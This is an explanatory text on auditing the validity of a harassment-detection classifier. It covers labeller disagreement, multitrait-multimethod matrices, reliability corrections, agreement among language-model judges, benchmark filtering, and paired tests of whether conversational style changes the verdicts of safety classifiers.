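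Oesterling and colleagues suggest separating three causes of disagreement between labellers. Some labellers may have misunderstood the task, like those who judged the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply, and need better instructions. The policy may be ambiguous. Some labellers marked a reply unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting to what the user had said, and the policy didn't settle whether changing the subject was enough. Or the labellers may hold different values, in which case somebody has to decide whose view the policy should adopt. The last two causes overlap, since clarifying an ambiguous word such as "degrading" often means choosing between values.

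Ambiguity seems to account for much of the disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models' labels differ from human labels mostly on texts that humans also label differently from one another, and that labels from different models vary more on those texts. This fits the view that the difficulty lies in the text or the instructions, but doesn't prove it, because models trained on human writing may have learned the same differences in values.

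For an audit, the harassment team needs one verdict per message. It should reach that verdict by applying or amending the policy, because a vote would produce a label without clarifying the rule. It should also keep each expert's original answers. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) proposes evaluating moderation models separately on items where labellers agreed and items where they didn't. An error on an agreed item, such as the message about the bus, is clear evidence against the classifier. If five experts split three to two over whether a joke about a named colleague's weight is degrading, a classifier's agreement with the minority is little evidence about its validity, and the policy's authors need to decide whether such jokes count as degrading.

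## Comparing the classifier with other measures of harm

Once the harassment team has a reference set, it can compare the classifier's scores with other measures of harassment, such as expert ratings, another vendor's classifier or a language model's judgments. Psychologists call agreement between independent measures of the same thing convergent evidence, but agreement supports the classifier only if the measures could have gone wrong in different ways.

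Suppose two measures each miss 20 of 100 harassing messages. If their misses are independent, they will disagree on about 32 messages and both miss about 4. Reading the 32 disagreements will reveal much about the faults of each measure. But if both measures miss the same 20 polite threats, they will agree on all 100 messages, and the comparison will reveal none of the misses.

The auditor should therefore write down how each measure is likely to fail before comparing any scores. Experts who answer the five questions about the policy's conditions may get tired or misjudge sarcasm. A classifier trained on hurried annotators' labels may score messages by their tone. The experts and the classifier probably make mistakes on different messages, but a second classifier trained on the same public data would probably repeat the first one's mistakes, even if another company built it.

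### A matrix of harms and methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to see how much of the agreement between measures comes from sharing a method. The investigator measures at least two traits by at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

For the harassment classifier, the second trait could be encouragement of self-harm, which the classifier also scores. The matrix below uses invented data for 500 messages, chosen so that both harms are common. The classifier, the experts and a language-model judge each rate every message from 0 to 10 for each harm. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities. For the experts, reliability is the correlation between two experts' ratings. For the classifier and the judge, it is the correlation between each one's scores for the original messages and its scores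 for lightly reworded versions.

| | CH | CS | EH | ES | JH | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, harassment (CH) | (0.81) | | | | | |
| Classifier, self-harm (CS) | 0.60 | (0.81) | | | | |
| Experts, harassment (EH) | 0.45 | 0.20 | (0.64) | | | |
| Experts, self-harm (ES) | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.20 | (0.64) | | |
| Judge, harassment (JH) | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.15 | (0.85) | |
| Judge, self-harm (JS) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.50 | (0.85) |

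The classifier's harassment score correlates at 0.45 with the experts' harassment ratings, which on its own is moderate convergent evidence. Campbell and Fiske also required discriminant evidence, which shows that a score does not correlate strongly with measures of things it should be distinct from. The 0.45 should exceed the correlations between the classifier's score for one harm and the experts' ratings of the other, and it does (they are 0.15 and 0.20). It should also exceed the correlation between the classifier's own scores for the two harms, but that is 0.60, so the classifier fails this second requirement.

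The classifier's harassment score predicts its self-harm score better than it predicts experts' harassment ratings. Both scores probably rise with something general, such as hostile wording. This is shared-method error, in which two scores have correlated errors because the same instrument produced them. A real overlap between the harms could also raise the correlation, because a message telling a named person to kill herself is both harassment and encouragement of self-harm. But experts' ratings of the two harms on the same messages correlate at only 0.20, so overlap probably explains only part of the 0.60 correlation between the classifier's scores.

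The judge's harassment score correlates with the classifier's at 0.65, the highest figure in the table outside the parentheses, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The judge's *self-harm* score also correlates with the classifier's harassment score, at 0.45, which is as high as the classifier's correlation with the experts' harassment ratings. Scores for two different harms, produced by two different methods, should have little in common beyond the harms' real overlap. Something in these messages evidently affects both the classifier's and the judge's scores but not the experts' ratings.

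A matrix needs at least two harms. With a third, such as hate speech, the auditor could also run another of Campbell and Fiske's tests, which checks whether the same pairs of harms correlate most strongly under every method.

### Correcting for unreliable measures

Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them. A standard formula estimates what the correlation would be if neither measure had any. If r is the observed correlation and the reliabilities are r₁ and r₂, then

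corrected r = r / √(r₁ × r₂).

For the classifier and the experts, this gives 0.45 / √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.45 / 0.72 = 0.625. The 0.72 is the highest correlation we would expect between their scores, even if they measured exactly the same thing, because both sets of scores contain noise.

The classifier still fails the test, even though 0.625 is more than 0.60, because the 0.60 needs correcting too. Both classifier scores have a reliability of 0.81, so the corrected value is 0.60 / 0.81, or about 0.74. Correcting the experts' 0.20 in the same way gives about 0.31, so most of the gap between the classifier and the experts remains.

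The correction also depends heavily on which reliability estimates are used. A classifier that always gives the same text the same score has a reliability of 1 if reliability means consistency across repeated scoring, and using that value lowers the corrected figure to about 0.56. With the original classifier reliability, lowering the experts' reliability from 0.64 to 0.36 would raise the corrected figure to 0.83. Less reliable expert ratings would then make the classifier look better, and with low enough reliabilities the formula gives correlations above 1.

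The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the classifier and the experts both score messages too high when they contain swearing, part of the 0.45 comes from shared error, and the formula enlarges that part too. The correction doesn't improve the classifier's verdicts either. The platform will still hide messages based on the noisy scores, so an audit should report 0.45 first and 0.625 beside it as an estimate.

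A better remedy is to collect more ratings. The average of three equally good experts, with independent errors, would have a reliability of about 0.84. If the corrected correlation of 0.625 is right, the classifier's correlation with that average should be about 0.52. Adding two experts per message would therefore test the correction and reduce the need for it.

### How far language-model judges agree

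Expert time is expensive, so many teams use a language model, or a panel of several, as the second measure. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala et al., May 2026) tested whether such judges agree with one another. The study collected GPT-4o-mini's replies to 356 requests. Of these, 300 concerned either advice in regulated fields such as finance or automated decisions about people, and 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. Six models then answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply, including whether it was safe, whether it was a refusal and whether it contained warnings.

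The study reports raw agreement and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but also works with more than two raters. The English results for three of the questions follow.

| Question | Advice and decisions: raw agreement | Advice and decisions: alpha | Violence and similar: raw agreement | Violence and similar: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reply safe? | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
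| Is it a refusal? | almost 100% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |

The judges agreed on the safety of advice about three quarters of the time, which was no better than chance. This can happen when most judges nearly always give the same answer. If five judges called every reply safe and the sixth called every reply unsafe, the average pair would agree on two thirds of the replies, and alpha would be −0.2. The actual results were fairly close to this. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice unsafe because it held that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields, while the other judges mostly passed it. A majority vote would have hidden that Haiku applied a different standard of safety.

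Consistency within a single judge is no substitute. GPT-4o-mini gave every advice reply the same safety verdict in all six languages tested, which is perfect consistency and tells an auditor nothing about which replies are dangerous. (It was also judging its own replies.)

Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no expert labels, so they could not determine which judge was right, and their violence results come from only 56 requests. They summarise the safety question as "Is the response safe?" A more detailed policy might have increased agreement between the judges, as Cisco's constitution did for harassment. The judges agreed most about refusals to violent requests, which are easy to see in the text, and much less about things that need interpretation. Polite threats also need interpretation, so the harassment team may find that judges disagree about them too.

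### Applying one criterion at a time

The matrix treats harassment as one trait, but the policy contains several conditions, and a judge might merge them into a general impression of badness. In September 2026, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether models can keep such criteria apart. They defined three:

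- surface expression, meaning severe or dominant offensive language;
- harmful intent, meaning that the author favours the harm and is not just quoting or criticising it;
- practical facilitation, meaning that the text itself contains usable methods or details.

Measuring accuracy on each criterion separately can hide a model's failure to distinguish between the criteria. A rude threat violates both the surface and the intent criterion, a message swearing at a blender violates only the surface criterion, and a polite threat violates only the intent criterion. A model that flags all three messages under both criteria is right on two of the three for each criterion, but it gets both answers right only for the rude threat. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored pairs of answers, and separately counted messages where two criteria require different answers and messages where they require the same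 answer.

They tested four models on four existing moderation datasets. The models tended to flag mild, joking or quoted language under the surface criterion, and to miss implicit hostility and concrete instructions under the intent and facilitation criteria. On Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 0.92 against the original labels, which merge several kinds of harm. When asked only about intent, it was 92 percent accurate because few comments had harmful intent, but it caught only a quarter of those that did. The models most clearly confused intent with facilitation, often giving the same answer to both when the correct answers differed.

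The reference labels may also be wrong. The datasets had no separate labels for the three criteria, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 score each text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as offensive wording, approval of harm and procedural detail, without telling it the criteria. Fixed rules then turned the scores into labels. For example, a text counted as showing harmful intent if its harm-theme and approval scores were both above 3 and approval exceeded neutrality by more than 2. On one dataset, these labels matched a simplified version of the original labels 86 percent of the time for surface expression, 75 percent for intent and 70 percent for facilitation. Some of the apparent failures on intent and facilitation may therefore be GPT-4.1's scoring errors. The researchers report that human annotators substantially agreed with a sample of the labels and that moderate changes to the thresholds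 didn't alter the main results, so label error probably doesn't explain all the failures.

If the finding holds for the judge in the harassment audit, the judge gives too much weight to rude wording and too little to politely worded threats. The audit is trying to detect these same mistakes in the classifier. Before using the judge's verdicts to check the classifier, the team should have it rate each condition separately and compare its answers with the experts' on messages that meet some conditions but not others.

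### Another classifier as the yardstick

Developers often validate a classifier that uses little compute against one that uses more. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this with its Claude models. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. The output gives whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, Claude Fable 5's self-assessments flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones.

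These percentages are shares of the conversations that the stronger classifier flagged, not of all harmful conversations, so they don't measure recall. Suppose that 125 conversations in a sample of 10,000 are harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 100 of them and nothing else. Self-assessment flags 78 of those 100. It also flags 1 percent of the other 9,900, or 99 conversations, which the comparison counts as false positives. If those 99 include all 25 harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed, self-assessment has caught 103 of 125, or 82 percent. If they include none, it has caught 78 of 125, or 62 percent. The published comparison doesn't show which case is true, but the lower figure is more likely if the two systems miss the same kinds of harm.

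There is reason to expect that they share some. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the technique from 凤凰网, says that Anthropic trained Claude on assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then rewarded it partly for giving priority scores close to that model's. Training this way passes on gaps in the stronger model's knowledge. If the same model also supplied the reference flags, the 78 percent mostly measures how well Claude copies it. Even if it didn't, two models from the same developer are not very independent. The report adds that the detection rate rose from about 16 percent in the smallest of four models tested to 96 percent in the largest. This could be because larger models are better at recognising harm or because they resemble the reference more closely.

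The comparison is still useful. A company that trusts the stronger classifier but can't afford to run it on everything needs to know how much it loses by using the cheaper one, and the 78 and 94 percent figures measure that directly. Anthropic also has some evidence from outside the comparison. Zhang and colleagues at Anthropic report that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. Some of the flags that no other system raised were therefore correct, and a score that counted every such flag as an error would have understated the value of self-assessment. To get similar evidence, the harassment team should give experts a sample of the disagreements in both directions, along with some messages that both classifiers passed, so that the experts can find polite threats that both missed.

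### Benchmarks that follow other policies

Public benchmarks are attractive as an independent measure because they offer thousands of labels that the classifier's developer did not write. But those labels follow each benchmark's own criteria, which may differ from the classifier's policy. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines seven benchmarks into a single task of deciding whether to flag an item. Under three of its seven rules, an item should be flagged if it falls into any of BeaverTails' harm categories, if it describes an action that the Ethics benchmark labels immoral, or if it is a ToxiGen statement about a group that people rated at least 4 out of 5 for toxicity. A harassment classifier should not flag a man's admission that he let his sister's dog go hungry, even though that may be immoral, because he has not harassed anyone.

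Safety-Flag keeps each benchmark's original labels, makes no claim to a universal safety policy and reports results for each benchmark separately. To check the conversion, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items under the released policy without seeing the existing labels. Their labels agreed closely with the converted ones (kappas of 0.89 and 0.87). This supports the conversion but doesn't test whether the labels match another platform's rules.

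The combined benchmark is most useful for showing whether a model flags too much or too little. It contains about 200 items from each source, and roughly half are harmful, so a model can't do well by flagging everything, as it could if every item were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 percent of the benign items and missed 8 percent of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10 percent of the benign items and missed 54 percent of the harmful ones. Differences between policies alone are unlikely to explain such lopsided errors. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. Dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, but several missed more harm in areas outside their documented coverage. These misses are real failures for a platform that needs those areas covered, but they don't show that a guard misapplies the policy it was built for.

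### Filtering a benchmark to fit the policy

An auditor could solve this problem by removing items whose labels conflict with the classifier's policy. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) did this in *Iris Content Guard*, which evaluates a classifier that the AI company Reflection built to score conversations for 14 kinds of harm. They had two language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, judge every item in ten public benchmark sets under Reflection's policy, and kept an item if at least one model agreed with its original label. This removed 16.0 percent of the requests and 16.2 percent of the responses.

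The filter discarded about 31 percent of the requests labelled harmful and 33 percent of the responses labelled harmful, but only about 3 percent of the items labelled safe. It removed 100 of the 239 HarmBench requests. Reflection's policy may well be narrower than the benchmarks' policies, and a good filter would then produce this pattern. Two language models that overlook subtle harm would also produce it.

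Filtering also changed which classifier came out ahead. On requests from the benchmark Aegis v2, F1 scores before and after filtering were:

| Model | All items | Filtered items |
|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 0.840 | 0.866 |
| Iris Content Guard | 0.801 | 0.945 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.765 | 0.942 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.754 | 0.936 |

Shieldstral led on the original labels and came last of these four on the filtered ones. The two models that had done the filtering gained the most. Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that the filtered results depend on those models' decisions, and they also publish the unfiltered scores, which lets readers see the reversal.

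Filtering still makes sense, because a classifier unfairly loses marks in the unfiltered scores when it follows its own policy and the benchmark follows a different one. If the discarded labels do contradict Reflection's policy, the right-hand column is the fairer comparison.

A filter can remove the items that would have exposed a mistake the classifier shares with the judges. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 messages that violate the harassment policy, 20 of them polite threats, and the classifier catches only the 80 rude ones, so its recall is 80 percent. Two judges that also rely on tone label 15 of the polite threats harmless, and the filter discards those 15 as policy conflicts. Recall on the remaining 85 messages is 94 percent, although the classifier hasn't changed.

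Iris Content Guard is exposed to this problem because language models also supplied much of its training signal. A panel of them labelled 60,361 training records under Reflection's policy. In a check against the majority label of three human annotators, the panel agreed on 88 percent of requests and 83 percent of responses. On Reflection's own benchmark, a different panel of three models labelled the test responses, while the request labels came from the level of harm assigned to each prompt. With every model limited to flagging 5 percent of safe items, Iris caught 93.2 percent of harmful responses, against 65.7 percent for the next best model. Its lead on requests was much smaller, at 78.6 against 66.1 percent. Shared error would produce a larger lead where language models wrote the test labels, though Iris may simply be better at judging responses. Using different models for the two panels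 reduces the risk of shared error but doesn't remove it.

For the harassment classifier, policy experts should read a random sample of the discarded items without seeing the original labels or any model's verdict. If they confirm that nearly all of the items fall outside the policy, the filter worked. If they find polite threats, the team should restore those items. For a small benchmark, it is better to have experts relabel the disputed items than to discard any. The filtering judges should not be among the models under comparison or have labelled the classifier's training data.

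## Testing whether conversational style changes the verdict

In the invented matrix above, something about the messages affected the classifier's and the judge's scores but not the experts' ratings. Hostile wording is the obvious explanation, but correlations can't confirm it, because hostile messages also differ from friendly ones in what they say. Reading a classifier's mistakes has the same weakness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed a toxicity classifier that made 118 false alarms and 120 misses on 4,000 online comments. The false alarms tended to be emotional or political comments that harassed nobody, and the misses tended to be indirect. A classifier that relied on tone would make these mistakes, but so might one that reacted to sensitive subjects.

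A paired style test distinguishes between the two explanations. The auditor rewrites a message in a different style without changing its substance, then runs the classifier on both versions. If both versions have the same label under the policy but get different verdicts from the classifier, one verdict is wrong. This is direct discriminant evidence, because only the style has changed.

### Writing the pairs

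An auditor can add text around a message or rewrite the message itself. Adding text leaves the original intact, but the added text must not contain anything relevant to the label. Rewriting better reflects how people's writing varies, but the new version may drop a detail or soften a threat.

Rewriting a message in a different style can easily change what it says. A blunt version of the message about the daughter's bus might say outright that the sender will hurt her, which is ruder than the original but also turns an implied threat into a stated one. If the classifier flags only the blunt version, the auditor can't tell whether it responded to the tone or the explicitness. A better test is to add a little swearing and leave the threat implied.

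Length and format each need their own pairs. Longer answers usually contain more information, so a judge that scores them higher may be responding to the information rather than the length. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) avoided this problem by using a language model to lengthen responses without adding anything new. For format, the auditor can present the same text as a paragraph and as a list.

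People then have to confirm that each new version still deserves the same label. For the harassment classifier, the policy experts should answer the five questions about the policy's conditions again, without seeing the original label or the classifier's verdict. Automated checks take less work but are less reliable. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a small language model paraphrase chatbot responses and discard any paraphrase that changed the meaning. They tested six guard models and counted a response as unstable if at least one of its paraphrases received a different label. Fewer than 1 percent of the responses that a guard had confidently called safe were unstable, compared with 24 to 83 percent of borderline responses and 36 to 75 percent of those confidently called unsafe.

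These rates probably include some legitimate changes of verdict. On a standard test of sentence similarity, the filter was correct for just over 90 percent of the pairs it accepted. If one paraphrase in ten alters the meaning, a set of ten has a 65 percent chance of containing at least one that does, and the guard may be right to label that one differently.

The auditor also needs some edits that *should* change the verdict, because a classifier that never flags anything passes every test of stability. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) presents an open-source library of such tests that includes both kinds of edit. Pinneri and Louizos ran into this problem when they trained guards to give every paraphrase of a response the set's average score. The guards became much more consistent, apparently by scoring everything as safer, but their accuracy fell. A more cautious training target also reduced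 label changes, and it raised accuracy by about 2.5 percent on average.

### When tone is part of the harm

One objection to this test is that a harassment classifier should respond to tone. People can degrade someone through contempt alone, and a test that treats contempt as merely a matter of style would penalise the classifier for detecting it.

Under some policies the objection is right, because making a comment politer can change its correct label. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) explains that Google's Perspective classifier defines toxic content as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The rating scale in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) uses nearly the same words. Other policies treat tone differently. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's definition of toxicity excludes "intense but non-toxic opinions", so anger alone shouldn't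 count. The policy in *Jagged Judges* (2026) covers mockery of identity groups, which depends heavily on manner, but it also covers neutral-sounding statements that marginalise a group, so a calm tone doesn't exempt a statement.

So the policy determines which features are irrelevant, and they may differ between conditions. Under the harassment policy, tone is irrelevant to threats but not to degradation, so the team can work through some pairs as follows.

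| First version | Second version | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| The message about the daughter's bus | The same message with swearing | No, both imply a threat |
| "Dana, this report is late and half the figures are wrong" | The same criticism, worded cheerfully | No, both criticise her work |
| The same message to Dana | The same message, plus a remark that she is worthless | Yes, the second degrades her |
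| The same message to Dana | "Well done, Dana, only half the figures are wrong this time" | The policy's authors must decide |

The team should fill in the last column before scoring anything. Otherwise they will be tempted to decide after a bad result that tone was relevant. Threats are the best place to start, since few people would argue that courtesy makes a threat acceptable. Dialect and reclaimed words need separate tests. Another test should check whether the classifier would follow a policy that treated tone differently.

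### Disagreement on repeated inputs

A classifier may give different verdicts on two versions of a message even if the change in style had no effect, because its verdicts can vary between runs on identical text. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Setting it to zero removes this randomness, but small numerical differences remain, partly because servers process requests in varying batches. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reran 11 judges at temperature zero, the share of verdicts that changed ranged from 0 to 5.7 percent, depending on the judge.

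The auditor therefore needs a baseline for how often the classifier gives different verdicts on identical inputs. This baseline has to come from the messages in the test, because the rate depends on the material. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) used a Claude model to judge responses from two other models. The judge gave different verdicts on 0.44 percent of pairs of identical responses from Llama 3.1 8B, and on 3.61 percent of those from Qwen 2.5 7B.

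A few items can also be far less stable than the average. For each of 29 questions, Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models 50 times each which of two good answers was better. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the model's own majority verdict. Each model was perfectly consistent on about a third of the questions, but on one question 56 percent of one model's verdicts differed from its most common answer. On average, it took 11 repeats for a majority vote to match the 50-repeat result 95 percent of the time. The answers were deliberately close in quality and the temperature allowed randomness, so verdicts should be much steadier on clear threats, though perhaps not on borderline messages such as a joke about a colleague's weight.

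*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, September 2026), a study of eight safety judges, measured the baseline by scoring most originals three times and counting any disagreement among the three verdicts. This standard is slightly strict, because a style test compares only two verdicts. If a judge flags a message with probability q each time, two verdicts differ with probability 2q(1 − q), while three are not all the same with probability 3q(1 − q), which is one and a half times as high. A real style effect could therefore fall just below the three-verdict baseline.

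The edited replies also need to be judged more than once. Adding one kind of commentary changed some of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and also made them less consistent. Its disagreement with itself rose from 0.5 percent on the original replies to 3.3 percent on the edited ones.

### McNemar's test

Suppose the harassment team writes 100 threats in blunt language, rewrites each one politely, and has the experts confirm that all 200 messages violate the policy. The classifier gives the following verdicts.

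| | Polite version flagged | Polite version passed |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt version flagged | 70 | 12 |
| Blunt version passed | 3 | 15 |

Recall is 82 percent on the blunt versions and 73 percent on the polite ones. The team can use McNemar's test to check whether chance could explain the difference. The test uses only the 15 pairs whose verdicts differ. In 12 of them the classifier caught only the blunt version, and in the other 3 it caught only the polite one. If politeness made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test gives the probability that 15 tosses would split 12 to 3 or more unevenly.

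In general, let n be the number of changed pairs and m the smaller of the two counts. When the counts differ, the exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With n = 15 and m = 3, this is 2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 32,768, or about 0.035. A split this uneven would occur in about 3.5 percent of such tests if politeness had no effect.

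The exact test is overly cautious, especially with few pairs. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) recommend a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split, C(n, m) / 2ⁿ, from the exact p-value. In this example, that lowers the p-value by 0.014, to 0.021. They calculated the mid-p version's false-alarm rate for 9,595 scenarios with no true difference, and it never exceeded the intended limit of 5 percent.

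Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the team had treated the blunt and polite messages as two unrelated groups of 100, the usual test for comparing 82 percent with 73 percent would have given a p-value of about 0.13, and the team might have concluded that tone didn't matter.

McNemar's test detects a *net* change in one direction. If politeness had led the classifier to miss 12 threats and catch 12 others, the p-value would be 1, even though style had changed 24 verdicts. The comparison with the baseline, which counts changes in both directions, can detect this effect. Suppose the team scores the blunt versions a second time and 4 verdicts change, 2 of them on messages whose verdicts also changed with politeness. Then 13 verdicts changed only with the rewriting and 2 only on the repeat. McNemar's test on 13 against 2 gives a mid-p value of about 0.004, so the rewriting changed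 verdicts more often than repetition did.

Detecting a small effect takes many pairs. If polite wording changes the verdict from harmful to harmless on 2 percent of threats and never does the reverse, 100 pairs will produce about two changes, and a 2 to 0 split is consistent with chance under any version of the test. With 300 pairs the team could expect about six changes, and a 6 to 0 split has an exact p-value of 0.03. Even if none of 100 verdicts changes, the true rate of change could be as high as 3 percent. If the team tests many styles, some will appear to matter by chance, so it should correct the p-values for the number of styles tested.

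The team should also record how much each score changed. With a threshold of 0.8, a drop from 0.81 to 0.79 changes the verdict while a drop from 0.99 to 0.82 does not, although the second drop shows much greater sensitivity to style.

Auditors who have many scored messages but no pairs can estimate the effect of style by regression. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes statistical models that estimate biases, such as a preference for longer outputs, alongside what the evaluation is meant to measure. Regression is useful for finding styles worth testing, but it adjusts only for recorded differences, so a paired test gives stronger evidence that style changes the verdict.

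### Style tests from 2025

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 judges from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation on responses about five kinds of harm. In one test, each judge compared a response with an edited copy and either chose the safer one or rated them equally safe. The edits included adding an apology, a citation or a friendly closing line, and making the response longer. Since the edits weren't supposed to affect safety, the right answer was always a tie. The table gives results for four judges. A preference of +100 means the judge always chose the edited copy as safer, and −100 means it always chose the original.

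| Judge | Agreement with people | Preference for copy with apology | Preference for longer copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | +97 | −25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | +66 | +8 |
| Command R Plus | 62% | −2 | 0 |
| Command R | 62% | −49 | +8 |

The judge that agreed most with human labels was strongly biased towards apologies, while one of the judges that agreed least was almost unaffected by them. High agreement with human labels therefore doesn't show that a judge's verdicts are unaffected by style. If most of the safe responses in the labelled data contain apologies, a judge that rates responses as safer when they contain apologies will also agree with the labels.

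The size of these preferences is weaker evidence about ordinary classifiers, which score one message at a time. A judge that has to compare two nearly identical texts may base its choice on a trivial difference. Yagubyan similarly found that judges often picked a winner between two answers whose separate scores differed by less than half a point out of ten. In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant edited all the responses from one of two competing models and measured how much its win rate changed. Apologies changed it by at most 15 percentage points, and length changed it by less than 2.5.

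*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four safety judges that score responses individually. A language model rewrote 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, each as a list, as a news report and as a story. People then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the original ones 99 to 100 percent of the time.

Lists made little difference. Stories made three of the judges pass a larger share of harmful responses as safe. This share, the false negative rate, rose from 0.12 to 0.36 for the HarmBench classifier, from 0.50 to 0.70 for ShieldGemma and from 0.02 to 0.12 for WildGuard. LLaMA Guard missed slightly fewer harmful responses in stories but flagged more safe ones as harmful.

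With 50 harmful responses, the largest increase amounts to 12 more misses and WildGuard's to 5. Eiras and colleagues left out error bars because the judges ran at temperature zero, but that removes only the judges' randomness, not the chance involved in which responses were sampled. Even if WildGuard's changes were five new misses and no corrections, the exact p-value would be 0.06 and the mid-p value 0.03. The result for the HarmBench classifier is much harder to attribute to chance. The human check used only two labels, so it could not record whether a story was still harmful but gave vaguer instructions than the original. A judge could reasonably be less sure about such a story.

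### Eight judges in 2026

Developers have since replaced most of the judges that both studies tested, so the studies are now mainly of historical interest. Zhou and colleagues used newer judges as well as some older ones, and a stricter design. They took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals and added fixed text before or after each one, leaving the original reply unchanged. They also separated commentary, such as disclaimers and moralising, from additions that made a new claim. Many earlier edits, including Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's apologies, mixed the two. Additions that made new claims changed more verdicts than commentary did, but they arguably altered the content, so commentary is the cleaner test of style.

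Commentary changed 2.1 percent of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, against a baseline of 0.5 percent, and 1.7 percent of those from Llama Guard 4, Meta's guard model for production use, against a baseline of 0.3 percent. It changed no more than 0.6 percent of the correct verdicts from any other language-model judge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen-Plus and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the average change from commentary was smaller than the baseline, so the study found no sign that commentary in general affected them. DeepSeek-Chat also changed little, but its baseline was 4.8 percent, so the study could easily have missed a small effect of style.

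The evidence that conversational style affects GPT-4o-mini's verdicts is good, but the direction of the effect is less certain. With the most influential commentary, the model passed 14 harmful replies that it had previously flagged and flagged 5 that it had previously passed. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.064 for that split, before any correction for the number of styles tested. But repeated scoring of the original versions of those 14 replies had produced the same verdict each time, so ordinary inconsistency is a poor explanation for the changes.

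The headline rates count only verdicts that were correct to begin with, so they also leave out some effects of style. One kind of closing remark led Llama Guard 4 to flag 16 harmful replies that it had missed, and never had the opposite effect. The study's rate of new errors for that remark is zero. In a validity audit, these 16 changes still count against the classifier as much as new errors would, because the verdict depended on something other than the content.

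Two people checked 100 of the changed verdicts, including some from additions that made claims. They confirmed that 90 were errors by the judge. In the other ten, the benchmark had mislabeled the reply as a refusal, even though it contained usable harmful content. An audit without this check would have counted those ten as judge errors.

Even an error of 2 percent can matter in research that compares AI models. If one model usually adds disclaimers to its answers and another doesn't, a judge with this bias could make the first look a point or two safer even if the two are equally harmful.

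### Grading only the content

GPT-4o-mini appears twice among the eight judges, with different grading prompts. The first prompt already included an instruction to judge content and not tone. The second was shorter and covered only whether the reply contained specific, actionable harmful content, regardless of tone or framing. With the second prompt, the average effect of commentary on harmful replies fell from 2.5 percent to about 0.1 percent. Since the model was the same, the improvement came from the prompt.

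However, the result for refusals went slightly the other way. Commentary changed 0.4 percent of correct verdicts on refusals with the first prompt and 2.3 percent with the second. That is only about six replies, too few to be confident in the result after correcting for multiple tests, but it is a reason to check for false alarms as well as misses.

Changing a grading prompt can also alter more than sensitivity to style. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 grading prompts, using one Claude model to grade responses from six models. Changes in surface wording alone shifted the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 10.8 percentage points on average. A team that adopts a new grading prompt should therefore rerun the whole reference set.

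Since contempt is relevant to degradation, the harassment team should include an instruction to ignore tone only in the question about threats.

### How a classifier learns to rely on style

A classifier can learn to rely on style even when every label in its training data is correct. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset for training guard models. The dataset contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labelled unharmful.

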